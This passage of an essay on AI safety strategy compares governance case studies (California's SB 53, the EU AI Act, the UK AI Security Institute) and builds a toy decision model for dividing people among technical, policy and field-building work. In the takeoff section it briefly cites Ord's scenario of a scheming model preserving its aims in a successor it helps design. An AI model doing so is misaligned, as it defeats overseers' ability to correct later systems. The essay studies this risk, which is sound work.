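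There is a case for the slower route. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, and that SB 53 generates evidence for better ones. This is reasonable in principle, but a law meant to generate evidence has a serious gap if it does not cover the year's best-known incident. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

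SB 53 has lasted so far. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, though New York's bill was already under way when California's passed. Moses warns that the US Justice Department has a task force aimed at state AI laws, including California's.

### The EU's long road

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The first bans applied in February 2025, almost four years after the proposal. Duties for general-purpose models followed that August, and most remaining rules in August 2026.

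The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, are taking longest. They depend on technical standards describing how companies can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026.

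By then the EU had postponed the rules. Parliament approved the change in mid-June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Some high-risk rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The last rules will therefore start to apply more than seven years after the proposal.

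In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and that delaying parts of it only gave the EU more time without fixing this. People worried about catastrophic risks have less reason to object to the delay, since the duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

The slow process also had one advantage. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations. People who wanted such rules could therefore amend an existing bill instead of starting a new one in 2023, which would probably have taken until late in the decade.

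### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, says that by the March 2024 Budget it had tested a frontier model before the model was released. It evaluated 16 models in its first year.

The institute could move this fast because it needed no new law. Companies agreed to give it access, and it hired people who already knew the work. AI Security Institute staff pages list a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and a chief scientist and research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

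The lack of a law is also the institute's main weakness, because a company can stop cooperating. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. When an MP asked about statutory powers the following July, the minister did not promise any (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Still, the institute has survived two changes of prime minister and a change of name, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It is less clear how much its early tests changed what companies did. Ilott and Leung stress that the tests inform governments and never certify a model as safe.

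### AI governance as a field

Ord gave AI governance, the field Allan Dafoe set out to found, as an example of slow work that proved worthwhile. Many governments now want to hire people from the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale in 2016, published its first research agenda in 2018 and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. It also trains people through fellowships.

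A GovAI job advertisement (2026) lists places where its alumni, staff and affiliates have worked, including the White House, the US Senate, the EU's AI Office, the UK institute and the leading AI companies. The list doesn't include dates or numbers, and some of these people may have held the posts before they were involved with GovAI.

Individual careers are more informative. Jade Leung worked at GovAI in its early years, led OpenAI's governance team, and then became the UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute. Elizabeth Seger, a former GovAI research scholar, is a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, according to GovAI's website. A fellow of ERA, another training programme,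 went on to a GovAI scholarship and then worked on AI governance at Microsoft, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*.

GovAI's people helped build a government institution of this kind about seven years after GovAI was founded. These careers show that the route exists, but not how many people tried it and failed, or where Leung and Seger would be without GovAI. Leung was also an early staff member, not a trainee.

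### What two years would have changed

The last two columns compare what would be in place if the critical period began now, in December 2026, with what would have been in place if it had begun two years earlier.

| Work | Start | First effect | Delay | In December 2024 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months | In wide use | In wide use |
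| Dangerous-capability tests | May 2023 | September 2023 | 4 months | Voluntary company policies | Some legal duties |
| US executive order | July 2023 | January 2024 | 6 months | In force | Revoked |
| California's laws | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | SB 1047 vetoed | SB 53 in force |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 10 months | Passed, but no duties yet | Mostly in force; high-risk rules to come |
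| UK institute | April 2023 | By March 2024 | 11 months or less | 16 models tested in first year | Larger, with no statutory powers promised |
| AI governance field | 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years | Supplying governments | Supplying governments |

(The executive order's start is the month the White House said it was drafting one. Its first effect is the deadline for requiring reports.)

If the critical period had come two years sooner, the voluntary measures would mostly have been ready, but the EU's and California's legal duties would not. The US order, by contrast, would have helped in 2024 but is no longer in force, so taking fast executive action too early can be as bad as taking it too late.

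Whether the work took effect in time depends on when the critical period is assumed to begin. If it had begun in December 2022, training on human feedback would have been ready just in time. If it had begun two years earlier, the method would still have been an experiment in summarising text.

Executive action took months and legislation took years, but speed does not explain which measures lasted. The British institute and the American order both took less than a year, but the institute had staff, a budget and ministers from both main parties who wanted to keep it, while the order's reporting duty depended on one president's signature. In the technical cases, the main difference was whether anyone was ready to use the result. Companies had no chatbot worth training in 2017, but by 2023 they had powerful models and the public was asking whether those models were safe.

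The short delays also don't include earlier work. The UK institute took less than a year partly because it could hire people who had spent much of the previous decade in AI research and governance. If the same opportunity had come in 2017, there would have been far fewer people to hire.

These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the projects that had an effect. A research agenda that no company adopted has no first effect to record, so it never enters a table like this one. Suppose ten projects start together, three have an effect after two, three and four years, and seven never do (invented figures). The average delay among the successes is three years, but someone funding a similar project would face a 70% chance of no effect.

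The cases are also not independent. The company policies, the American order and the British institute all date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released, so they are evidence about a single unusual period. The table shows when each effect began, but not whether it reduced the danger.

### Where technical and policy work needed each other

The EU's high-risk rules are the clearest case of policy work being delayed by unfinished technical work. Lawmakers passed the rules before companies had agreed standards for meeting them, and the EU gave the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. The first standard was ready 41 months after the Commission requested it. If the Commission had requested it when proposing the law in April 2021, and the work had taken as long, it would have been ready in about September 2024. But starting early would have saved less time than that, because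 the people writing the standard would have been working from a draft law that kept changing.

California's abandoned audits also depended on field-building. Legislators wanted to wait, partly because there were too few auditors. A programme that trained auditors in 2023 would have looked like slow work at the time, but it might have removed that reason for delay.

Technical work has needed policy work too. A company can drop a voluntary testing policy when a competitor releases a model first, but a legal duty to test is harder to drop. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, the UK institute's predecessor, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The government needed technical people to develop them. The Taskforce's progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) lists Paul Christiano, first author of the human-feedback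 paper, on the advisory board.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, research can partly replace influence, but the EU case suggests that sometimes neither can replace the other. Another lobbyist adds very little if a law needs a test that does not exist, and another test adds very little if nobody has to run it.

Technical and policy work still compete for people. An evaluator who joins the UK institute leaves a vacancy at a company or research group. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. If that is roughly right, moving five researchers with an aptitude for politics would increase the group by a third and hardly reduce the technical workforce. The cases support continuing both kinds of work, but they don't show the best ratio between them.

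### Work that may have done harm

Training AI systems with human feedback made them easier to direct, but also easier to sell. In the 2022 paper that introduced its new default models, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This safety method made the product much more useful, and ChatGPT's success then drew enormous investment into AI. If this brought the critical period forward by a year, every slower safety project had a year less to produce results.

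The method's defenders can reply that companies had strong reasons to make chatbots follow instructions and would soon have found another way. ChatGPT also frightened governments into acting, and the American order and British institute both followed within a year. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2017 research, so it is uncertain whether its overall effect was good or bad.

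Field-building can misfire in a similar way. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, gives a rough estimate of 30 alumni working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some may be making safety-conscious decisions there, but others may only be speeding up AI development.

Placing people in government can also provoke a backlash. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies suggesting that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Fair or not, the charge made the work a partisan target shortly before the presidency changed parties.

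Whether export controls help or backfire may depend on the timeline. In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that the US chip controls of October 2022 may have backfired by 2035, because China will have had a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He adds that the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

Ord offers this as a possibility. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are responsible only for whatever they added. But a small example shows how much could depend on the forecast. Suppose the controls are worth 3 units if transformative AI comes early and cost 2 if it comes late (invented figures), and p is the probability that it comes early. Their expected value is:

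3p − 2(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 40%. Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years gives −1, and even odds give +0.5. Decision rules that need no probabilities also give conflicting results. Maximin rules out the controls because their worst result is −2, while doing nothing scores 0. Minimax regret favors them because doing nothing could forgo 3 units, while the controls could lose only 2.

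A planner who got the timeline wrong here would have made things worse, whereas with most slow projects they would only have wasted some effort. Lifting the controls later would not undo the harm, since China would keep the factories and the skills.

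## A worked comparison of portfolios across futures

The chip-control example used only two futures and one probability. Comparing whole portfolios involves many combinations of timeline, takeoff and payoff delay, and robust decision making (RDM) is designed for this kind of problem. Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of how to divide AI safety work, but two writers have proposed something close to one, and RAND has completed a study of a related question. A small model with invented inputs can show how the comparison would work and how easily its result changes.

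### What people have proposed and what they have finished

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a 2023 series on the Effective Altruism Forum (not the RAND publication with almost the same title), proposes using these methods for AI governance. Its second article recommends an agent-based model, a simulation in which AI developers, regulators and the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. The analyst would identify the scenarios with bad outcomes, use a search algorithm to look for combinations of policies that do well in those scenarios, then test the combinations on tens of thousands of others.

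The article suggests entries for most of an XLRM table. Its uncertainties include how fast AI capability rises, how many secret AI projects exist and how willing the public is to push back. Its policy levers include audits, licences, monitoring the chip supply chain and funding alignment research. Its measures of performance range from how often AI systems cause harm to what it costs companies to comply with the rules. The levers therefore include both technical and policy work, but not recruiting or training.

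The article says much less about the relationships between actions and results. It warns against borrowing standard economic models, which tend to assume perfect foresight, but it has no equations of its own. One commenter asked what priorities the method would imply given real timelines and research agendas. The author replied that it was hard to say before anyone had built the model, and that nobody had yet used the framework for this purpose.

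Three years later, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (2026), a proposal on LessWrong, still found no sign of anyone doing this kind of modeling. It proposes shared software that generates tens of thousands of futures, or a consultancy that adapts the software for each think tank. It also warns that if the idea succeeds, think tanks that all use one model may fail together, whereas those that plan separately make different mistakes. Funders who all used one model would face the same risk.

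RAND has completed an RDM study of AI policy, though on a different subject. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) compared 81 packages of automation incentives across thousands of futures, scoring them on growth, inequality, regret and how often they achieved the desired result. All the best packages strongly encouraged "vertical" automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. Whether to also encourage "horizontal" automation, in which machines take over new tasks from people, depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

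A funder would want this sort of answer about safety work, with something to do in any case and a short list of facts that determine what else to do. But Sytsma could build on existing economic theories of how automation affects output, and AI safety has no comparable theory.

Other projects supply parts of what an RDM study would need. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai* (2026) simulates the feedback between AI capability, public harm and regulation. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) has generative AI rewrite and evaluate many scenarios to see what a policy might change. Meyer's *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) uses AI to turn written arguments into formal probability models. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project asks people to write one plausible story in which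 their proposal makes the world better, because many proposals run into trouble at that point. None of these projects compares ways of dividing a community's people among technical, policy and field-building work.

Recommendations are easier to find than results. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments choosing which emergency capabilities to build. It suggests prioritising capabilities that are valuable in many futures, and those that offer cheap protection against the most severe ones. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise for a single date. Both recommendations seem reasonable, but neither covers the case where the portfolio that protects best against the worst future does poorly in most of the others.

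### A small model

Imagine a community of 1,000 people who must choose a portfolio now, before they know how long they have. All the inputs here are invented. The community assigns shares t, p and f of its people to technical work, policy work and field-building, and the three shares add up to 1. By the critical period, each field-builder has added g new workers, half of whom do technical work and half policy work. The value of the portfolio is:

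value = b × √(t + gf/2) + (1 − b) × √(p + gf/2)

The square roots give diminishing returns, so a community needs four times as many technical workers to get twice as much from them. The weight b is how much technical work matters compared with policy work. A community with 1,000 people in technical work and another 1,000 in policy would score 1.

The comparison covers three futures. In the early future, the critical period ends before any recruit is useful, so g is 0. In the middle future g is 2, and in the late future it is 5. These last two figures are somewhat generous, since the middle estimate from the workforce data was 1.7 added workers per field-builder after five years and 3.1 after ten.

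Suppose the community has 400 technical workers, 400 policy workers and 200 field-builders. In the middle future, the field-builders have added 200 recruits to each of the other two groups, so each has 600 people. The score is the square root of 0.6, or 0.77, whatever the value of b, because the two groups are the same size.

### Why takeoff could move the weight either way

The example sets b at either 0.7, where technical work matters more, or 0.3, where policy work does. The speed of takeoff doesn't determine which value to use, because there are good arguments for pairing a fast takeoff with either one.

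A fast takeoff could raise b. Legislation usually takes years, so once AI does most AI research, the outcome may depend on the safety methods companies already have. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord says that a scheming model could preserve its aims in the successor it helps design. One alignment failure might then compromise every later generation.

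But a fast takeoff could also lower b. Ord points out that five years of progress in one year might skip the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation, and might put the first company effectively years ahead of its rivals. Rules and agreements would have to exist beforehand, which makes early policy work more valuable. Gan's models of takeoff may provide another reason to value it. If AI can do much of the safety research by then, a lot depends on how much computing power companies have to set aside for it, which is partly a question of policy.

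A slow takeoff also doesn't clearly favour either policy or technical work. Ord thinks gradual progress would make the danger visible and an agreement between the United States and China more plausible, which favours policy work. It would also let people correct AI systems as problems appear and monitor them with interpretability tools, which favours technical work. The example therefore combines both values of b with every value of g, making six futures.

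### Scores for six portfolios

Where a cell has two scores, the one on the left is for b = 0.7 and the one on the right for b = 0.3. The brackets give the shares for technical work, policy work and field-building.

| Portfolio | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical (1, 0, 0) | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 |
| All policy (0, 1, 0) | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
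| Half and half (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mixed (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Field-building heavy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| Technical-leaning (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.90 |

Half and half beats both all technical and all policy in every future, so nobody using a sensible decision rule would choose either of those from this list. The margin is tiny in futures that suit the specialised portfolio (0.71 against 0.70) and large in those that don't. The tiny margin depends on setting b at 0.7. At 0.8, all technical would score 0.80 and be preferable to half and half. Even then, the best split without field-building would keep about 6% of people in policy work, because the first few people there achieve much more than the last few in technical work.

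For the three portfolios with equal numbers of technical and policy workers, the formula simplifies to:

value = √((1 + (g − 1) × f) ÷ 2)

Moving people into field-building therefore raises the score whenever g is above 1 and lowers it whenever g is below 1. At g = 1, a field-builder adds exactly one worker, which replaces the one the community gave up. At the middle rate from the workforce data, g reaches 1 after about three years. At the highest rate this takes about a year and a half, and at the lowest rate it never happens.

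The mixed portfolio is not the best in any single future. Half and half beats it when g is below 1, and field-building heavy beats it when g is above 1. Any case for the mixed portfolio would have to rest on the planner not knowing g.

### The rules disagree

The next table applies the decision rules to the six futures. Regret is relative to the best of the six portfolios in the same future.

| Portfolio | Worst score | Worst regret | Worst proportional regret | Futures with a score of at least 0.6 |
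|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical | 0.30 | 1.00 | 77% | 3 of 6 |
| All policy | 0.30 | 1.00 | 77% | 3 of 6 |
| Half and half | 0.71 | 0.60 | 46% | 6 of 6 |
| Mixed | 0.63 | 0.36 | 27% | 6 of 6 |
| Field-building heavy | 0.45 | 0.26 | 37% | 4 of 6 |
| Technical-leaning | 0.55 | 0.40 | 31% | 5 of 6 |

Maximin selects the half-and-half portfolio because it has no field-builders, and any portfolio that includes them does worst if AI comes early. Minimax regret selects the field-building-heavy portfolio. Its regret is 0.26 if AI comes early, while the half-and-half portfolio's is 0.60 if AI comes late, because by then field-building would have produced a community several times the size. Proportional regret selects the mixed portfolio.

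The two regret rules give different results because scores are higher in the late future. The mixed portfolio's largest loss is 0.36, in the late future, but that is only 27% of what was achievable there. The field-building heavy portfolio loses a smaller amount in the early future, but a larger proportion, because much less was achievable. There seems to be no neutral way to choose between the rules. Absolute regret suits someone who thinks a community's effort in the late future is worth more because there is more of it, and proportional regret suits someone who thinks each future is a separate chance to prevent a catastrophe.

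Expected value needs the odds. Suppose the middle and late futures are equally likely, and so are the two values of b. Of half and half, mixed and field-building heavy, the mixed portfolio then has the highest expected value only if the chance of the early future is between about 56% and 67%. Below that range field-building heavy wins, and above it half and half does. (Technical-leaning never beats mixed at these odds. It would if the chance that technical work matters more were above about 66%, and in the late future 57% would be enough.)

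The mixed portfolio is best over such a narrow range of odds that it seems a poor choice for anyone willing to state odds, partly because the list of portfolios is so short. A planner who could choose any share would put 60% of people into field-building if the chance of the early future were 48%, 20% if it were 64%, and none if it were 71%. An intermediate share is best across much of that range, but the right share changes quickly with the odds.

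The range also depends on g. If we use the workforce data's middle estimates of 1.7 and 3.1 instead of 2 and 5, the mixed portfolio is best between about 45% and 55%. With the lowest estimates, 0.3 and 0.6, the half-and-half portfolio is best whatever the odds, because a field-builder never adds as much as the community gave up.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord calls it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the most impact. By regret he means the feeling of having been a chump when AI suddenly makes years of work on a project obsolete, and he worries that this feeling puts people off slow work. Savage's rule favours slow work in this example, because it also counts the regret of someone who prepared for early AI and then had fifteen years in which to build a field, and that regret is larger. Ord's objection still applies to both ways of minimising regret,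 since someone with good probability estimates has no obvious reason to ignore them.

### Where each portfolio fails

Six futures are too few to find the conditions for failure, so the next step is to let g range from 0 to 5 and b from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose a portfolio fails if it scores below 0.6. The half-and-half and mixed portfolios never fail. The all-technical portfolio fails whenever b is below 0.6, and the all-policy portfolio fails whenever b is above 0.4. Each of these two fails in three-quarters of the futures.

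Field-building heavy fails when:

0.2 + 0.3g < 0.36

This happens when g is below about 0.53, whatever b is. That single condition describes the failures with 100% coverage and 100% density. People could also check it, at least roughly. At the middle rate from the workforce data, g is 0.5 after two years, so this portfolio would narrowly fail if the critical period were two years away. At the lowest rate, g would take about eight years to pass the threshold.

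Technical-leaning fails only when two things go wrong together. Recruits have to be few, and policy work has to matter more than the portfolio assumed. The smallest box that contains all the failures has these limits:

- g is below 0.59
- b is below 0.47.

The box contains every failure (100% coverage), but only about half of the cases in it are failures (its density). Within the box, the boundary between failure and success is close to a diagonal line, because a few more recruits can make up for a somewhat lower b. The portfolio fails at any b below 0.47 when g is 0, but only at b below about 0.33 when g is 0.5. A smaller box, with g below 0.29 and b below 0.38, would contain only failures, but slightly less than half of all the failures.

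The larger box is probably more useful for a community with this portfolio. It shows roughly when to worry, and false alarms do little harm if the response is to look more closely. The smaller box would suit a drastic response, such as moving a fifth of the technical staff into policy.

Technical-leaning fails in about 2.5% of the futures and field-building heavy in about 11%, but this doesn't show that technical-leaning is much safer, because the percentages come from spreading g evenly between 0 and 5. A person who expects AI within two years would put most of the weight on the part of the range where both can fail.

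The results also depend on the threshold of 0.6. At 0.75, the half and half portfolio fails in every future, the mixed portfolio fails when g is below about 1.6, and the field-building heavy portfolio fails only when g is below about 1.2. The field-building heavy portfolio, which looked riskier before, now passes in more futures than either of the others. The higher threshold represents the view that the problem is so hard that no division of today's community would be good enough both when technical work matters more and when policy work does. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to accept the risk of relying on growth.

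### What the answer depends on

The choice of portfolio depends on how quickly returns to direct work diminish. Cotton-Barratt's assumption that an extra unit of work is worth about 1/x, where x is the total, implies logarithmic rather than square-root returns. With logarithmic returns, the minimax-regret choice changes from field-building heavy to mixed. Cook and Corlouer raise research spending to the power 0.3 and influence to the power 0.2. Applied to the number of workers, a power of 0.3 leaves field-building heavy just ahead, while 0.2 puts mixed ahead. If returns did not diminish at all, all technical would score 0.70 in the early future when b is 0.7, compared with 0.50 for an even split. The advice to spread direct work across both kinds therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as on not knowing b.

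In the formula, technical and policy work have diminishing returns, but each field-builder adds the same number of recruits no matter how many field-builders there are. This is probably the formula's least realistic feature, because few senior people are available to supervise newcomers. If the early future has a one in three chance, the formula would put about 85% of the community into field-building, which is a reason to distrust it.

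Suppose instead, more realistically, that recruits increase with the square root of the number of field-builders, and that the mixed portfolio's results stay the same. Tripling the field-builders from 200 to 600 then increases recruits by only 73%. The field-building heavy portfolio falls from 0.89 to 0.74 in the middle future and from 1.30 to 1.03 in the late one. The mixed portfolio is now the best of the six whenever AI arrives in the middle period and technical work doesn't matter more, and it is the choice under both regret rules. It also has the highest expected value of the three balanced portfolios if the chance of the early future is between about 12% and 67%. No other change tried here helps the mixed portfolio as much.

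**An equal split of recruits.** Most fellowships train researchers. If all the recruits went into technical work and policy work mattered more, the field-building-heavy portfolio would score 0.67 in the middle future, lower than the half-and-half portfolio, and 0.85 in the late future. Much of the benefit of field-building in the example therefore comes from recruits going where people are needed.

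Because the formula adds the technical and policy terms, a lot of one kind of work makes up for having none of the other. The EU's missing standards suggest that this doesn't always hold. If the terms are instead multiplied, with b and 1 − b as exponents, the three balanced portfolios keep the same scores, but the all-technical and all-policy portfolios score zero in every future.

The formula assumes that an extra worker always helps. If one recruit in four did work that cancelled out a colleague's, g would fall from 2 to 1, and the three balanced portfolios would tie at 0.71 in the middle future. Work that brings the critical period forward, as training on human feedback may have done, is a more troubling kind of harm. If the community's work turned the late future into the middle one, the field-building-heavy portfolio would drop from 1.30 to 0.89 and the mixed portfolio from 0.95 to 0.77,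 while the half-and-half portfolio would lose nothing. RDM normally treats the timeline as outside the planner's control, so a proper study would have to model part of it as dependent on the community's work.

The comparison assumes that the community keeps its first portfolio whatever happens, but many field-builders could do some direct work if AI came early. If those 600 people were half as productive as the existing technical and policy staff, the field-building-heavy portfolio would score 0.59 in the early future instead of 0.45. Its worst regret would fall to 0.12, or 16%, and it would rank first under both regret rules. The value of a flexible portfolio depends on whether people notice the change in time and can act on it.

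The comparison so far assumes that only people do research. Suppose instead that, in every future, AI systems also do as much technical safety work as the entire present community could. Human technical workers then add less. The all-policy portfolio scores 1.00 in every future, so under maximin it beats the half-and-half portfolio, whose worst score is 0.86. The mixed portfolio does best under both regret rules.

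Whether AI will do this work depends partly on the companies. In his introduction to an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin notes that companies plan to redirect AI labour to alignment and security during a takeoff, but that none has committed to a particular fraction. Competition could make even a sincere promise very hard to keep. If policy work secures the computing power for this work, it also produces technical work, and a model that treats the two separately undervalues policy.

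The six portfolios leave out an obvious one, in which everybody does field-building. It scores 0 in the early future, 1.00 in the middle one and 1.58 in the late one. No cautious planner would choose it, but adding it raises the best available score in the late future, which increases the regret of every other portfolio there. The mixed portfolio's worst proportional regret rises from 27% to 40%. The field-building-heavy portfolio stays at 37%, so it becomes the choice with the lowest worst-case proportional regret.

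The water contract example had the same problem. One remedy is to compare each portfolio with the best possible division of people in each future, whether or not that division is on the list. The worst proportional regret is then 40% for the mixed portfolio and 41% for the field-building heavy one, which is nearly a tie. If the planner can also choose any division, they would put nobody into field-building under maximin, about 40% of people under proportional regret and about 57% under absolute regret, with the rest split equally between technical and policy work. The rules therefore still disagree, but mixed was chosen over field-building heavy largely because of which six portfolios were on the list.

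### Which conclusions survive

The most robust result is that putting everyone into technical work, or everyone into policy work, prepares badly for futures that might need either. In the original model, these portfolios come last under maximin, both regret rules and the count of acceptable futures. They still do badly after the changes to field-building and to the split of recruits. But the result depends on diminishing returns and real doubt about b, and putting everyone into policy becomes the cautious choice when there is a large supply of AI researchers. Putting everyone into field-building is also a partial exception. It has the worst possible score in the early future, but when it is included among the options, its worst absolute regret is smaller than that of the half-and-half portfolio.

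The example also supports the narrower claim that the value of field-building depends mainly on whether each field-builder can add more than one useful worker before the critical period. We can't tell from the workforce data whether this is possible. People who disagree about how much field-building to fund could argue directly about how many useful workers each field-builder adds, and might find that some of their disagreement isn't about timelines.

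The example doesn't support any particular percentage. Reasonable changes to the rule, the returns or the list of options moved the best share for field-building from zero to more than half. A fuller study could replace some of the invented inputs with estimates, and should test many more portfolios. People would still have to say whether they care most about the worst case, the largest loss or the average, because computing more futures can't settle that.

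## Signs that should change the allocation

The worked example mostly kept each portfolio fixed once the community had chosen it. Real funders can change their minds, and Dynamic Adaptive Planning helps them prepare to. It is one of five methods in the 2019 book on deep uncertainty that RAND helped to fund. The planner starts now on work useful in most futures, then writes down the assumptions the plan depends on. For each important assumption, the planner agrees in advance on a signpost, which is an observable event that would be a reason to reconsider, and prepares a response.

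A funder who pays for a two-year fellowship for new graduates is assuming that the critical period won't begin before the fellows are useful. The funder could use a measure of how much AI research is done by AI as the signpost. Noticing the signpost would achieve very little, though, unless the funder had already written a break clause into the second year's grant and kept a list of experienced engineers who would accept a three-month placement.

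### What to start now

Sarma and colleagues divide investments by how much they depend on timelines. They think that, whatever the timeline, governments should build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. For research funders, they recommend better forecasting and better measurement of what AI can do. Other strategies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements if advanced AI will come soon, or waiting to see how jobs change if it won't.

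This distinction is useful, but the first list is less robust than it sounds. They illustrate it with the dates 2030 and 2050, and concede that many of these preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. A new evaluation institute is a good investment for 2030 but might be useless in 2027, while hiring two more people at an existing institute could help in either case.

They also argue that different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed changes in employment, provided governments have already set up a way to deliver it. By the same reasoning, a funder deciding whether to hire more evaluators shouldn't wait for effects on GDP.

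### Whether switching is easier in one direction

The option-value argument favours starting with work suited to short timelines, because people can still turn to slower plans if timelines prove longer. The exception is work that has to grow over many years, such as building a community, because nobody can rush it at the end.

An example with invented figures shows how much the exception matters. A group can do urgent work, worth 1 unit if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late, or build a training network, worth V if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. It will learn which case it is in after two years, when it will be too late to start the urgent work. If the network grows by 20% a year, starting two years late leaves it about 31% smaller at any later date. With p as the probability of early AI, the group should do the urgent work first if:

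p > 0.31 × (1 − p) × V

If early AI has an even chance, urgent work should come first unless the network is worth more than about 3.3 times as much. If the chance is only one in five, the network should come first even if the two are equally valuable. Option value is therefore a good argument only for people who think early AI is fairly likely.

The argument also depends on switching being quick. If retraining and hiring take another year, the network starts three years late and is 42% smaller, and the threshold at even odds falls from 3.3 to about 2.4.

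Retraining becomes harder for an individual to justify as the critical period approaches. Someone who loses a year of work to retraining must become 11% more effective to make up for it if ten years remain, but twice as effective if only two do. A sign that AI is close is therefore a reason for many people to stay in their current jobs, unless they can start the new one almost immediately.

Changing priorities also harms organisations. A policy group that drops a subject whenever forecasts move will lose the trust of the officials who relied on it. A training programme that closes loses its mentors, who may not come back when it reopens. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that, in national research policy, stopping and starting as timeline estimates shift is expensive because research programmes and a trained workforce take years to develop. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then sharply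 earlier within about three years, so a funder who had followed every revision would have caused these losses twice.

A community can also overreact because everyone reads the same news. The workforce data showed roughly 560 people in technical work and 470 in policy work. Suppose this division is right today, returns diminish at Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rate, and some event makes policy work 20% more valuable. About 47 technical workers, or one in twelve, should then move to policy. If all 560 separately conclude that policy is now the better choice, far too many will apply for the same jobs. A prepared response should specify roughly how many people ought to move, and preferably which ones.

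### How close two signposts are

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should revise assumptions about longer timelines if, for example, AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

The first sign is hard to check because AI is nearing the limit of what current tests can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found one model could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest its tasks could measure. A two-week project takes a person about 80 working hours, five times as long. If the length doubled every four months (an assumed rate), AI would get from 16 hours to 80 in about nine months, or by early 2027. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities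 are also getting harder to measure. AI may therefore reach this point some time before an outside test can confirm it.

The best-known figures for the second signpost come from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without human help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

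OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, whereas the signpost concerns a share of all AI research, so the figure should not be read as almost 50%. If a team has 100 hours of work, delegates 30 of them and gets usable results from 46% of those, AI has done about 14% of the work. If the team delegates 80 hours at the same success rate, AI has done about 37%. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

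Anthropic has published a closer measure, an index that weights tasks by the human working time they would take. By this index, its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). However, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is arguably less than substantial automation, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

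Two data points give only a rough idea of how near the threshold is. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass 50% around February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it passed 50% in about October 2026. It could also level off, because the first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest to automate.

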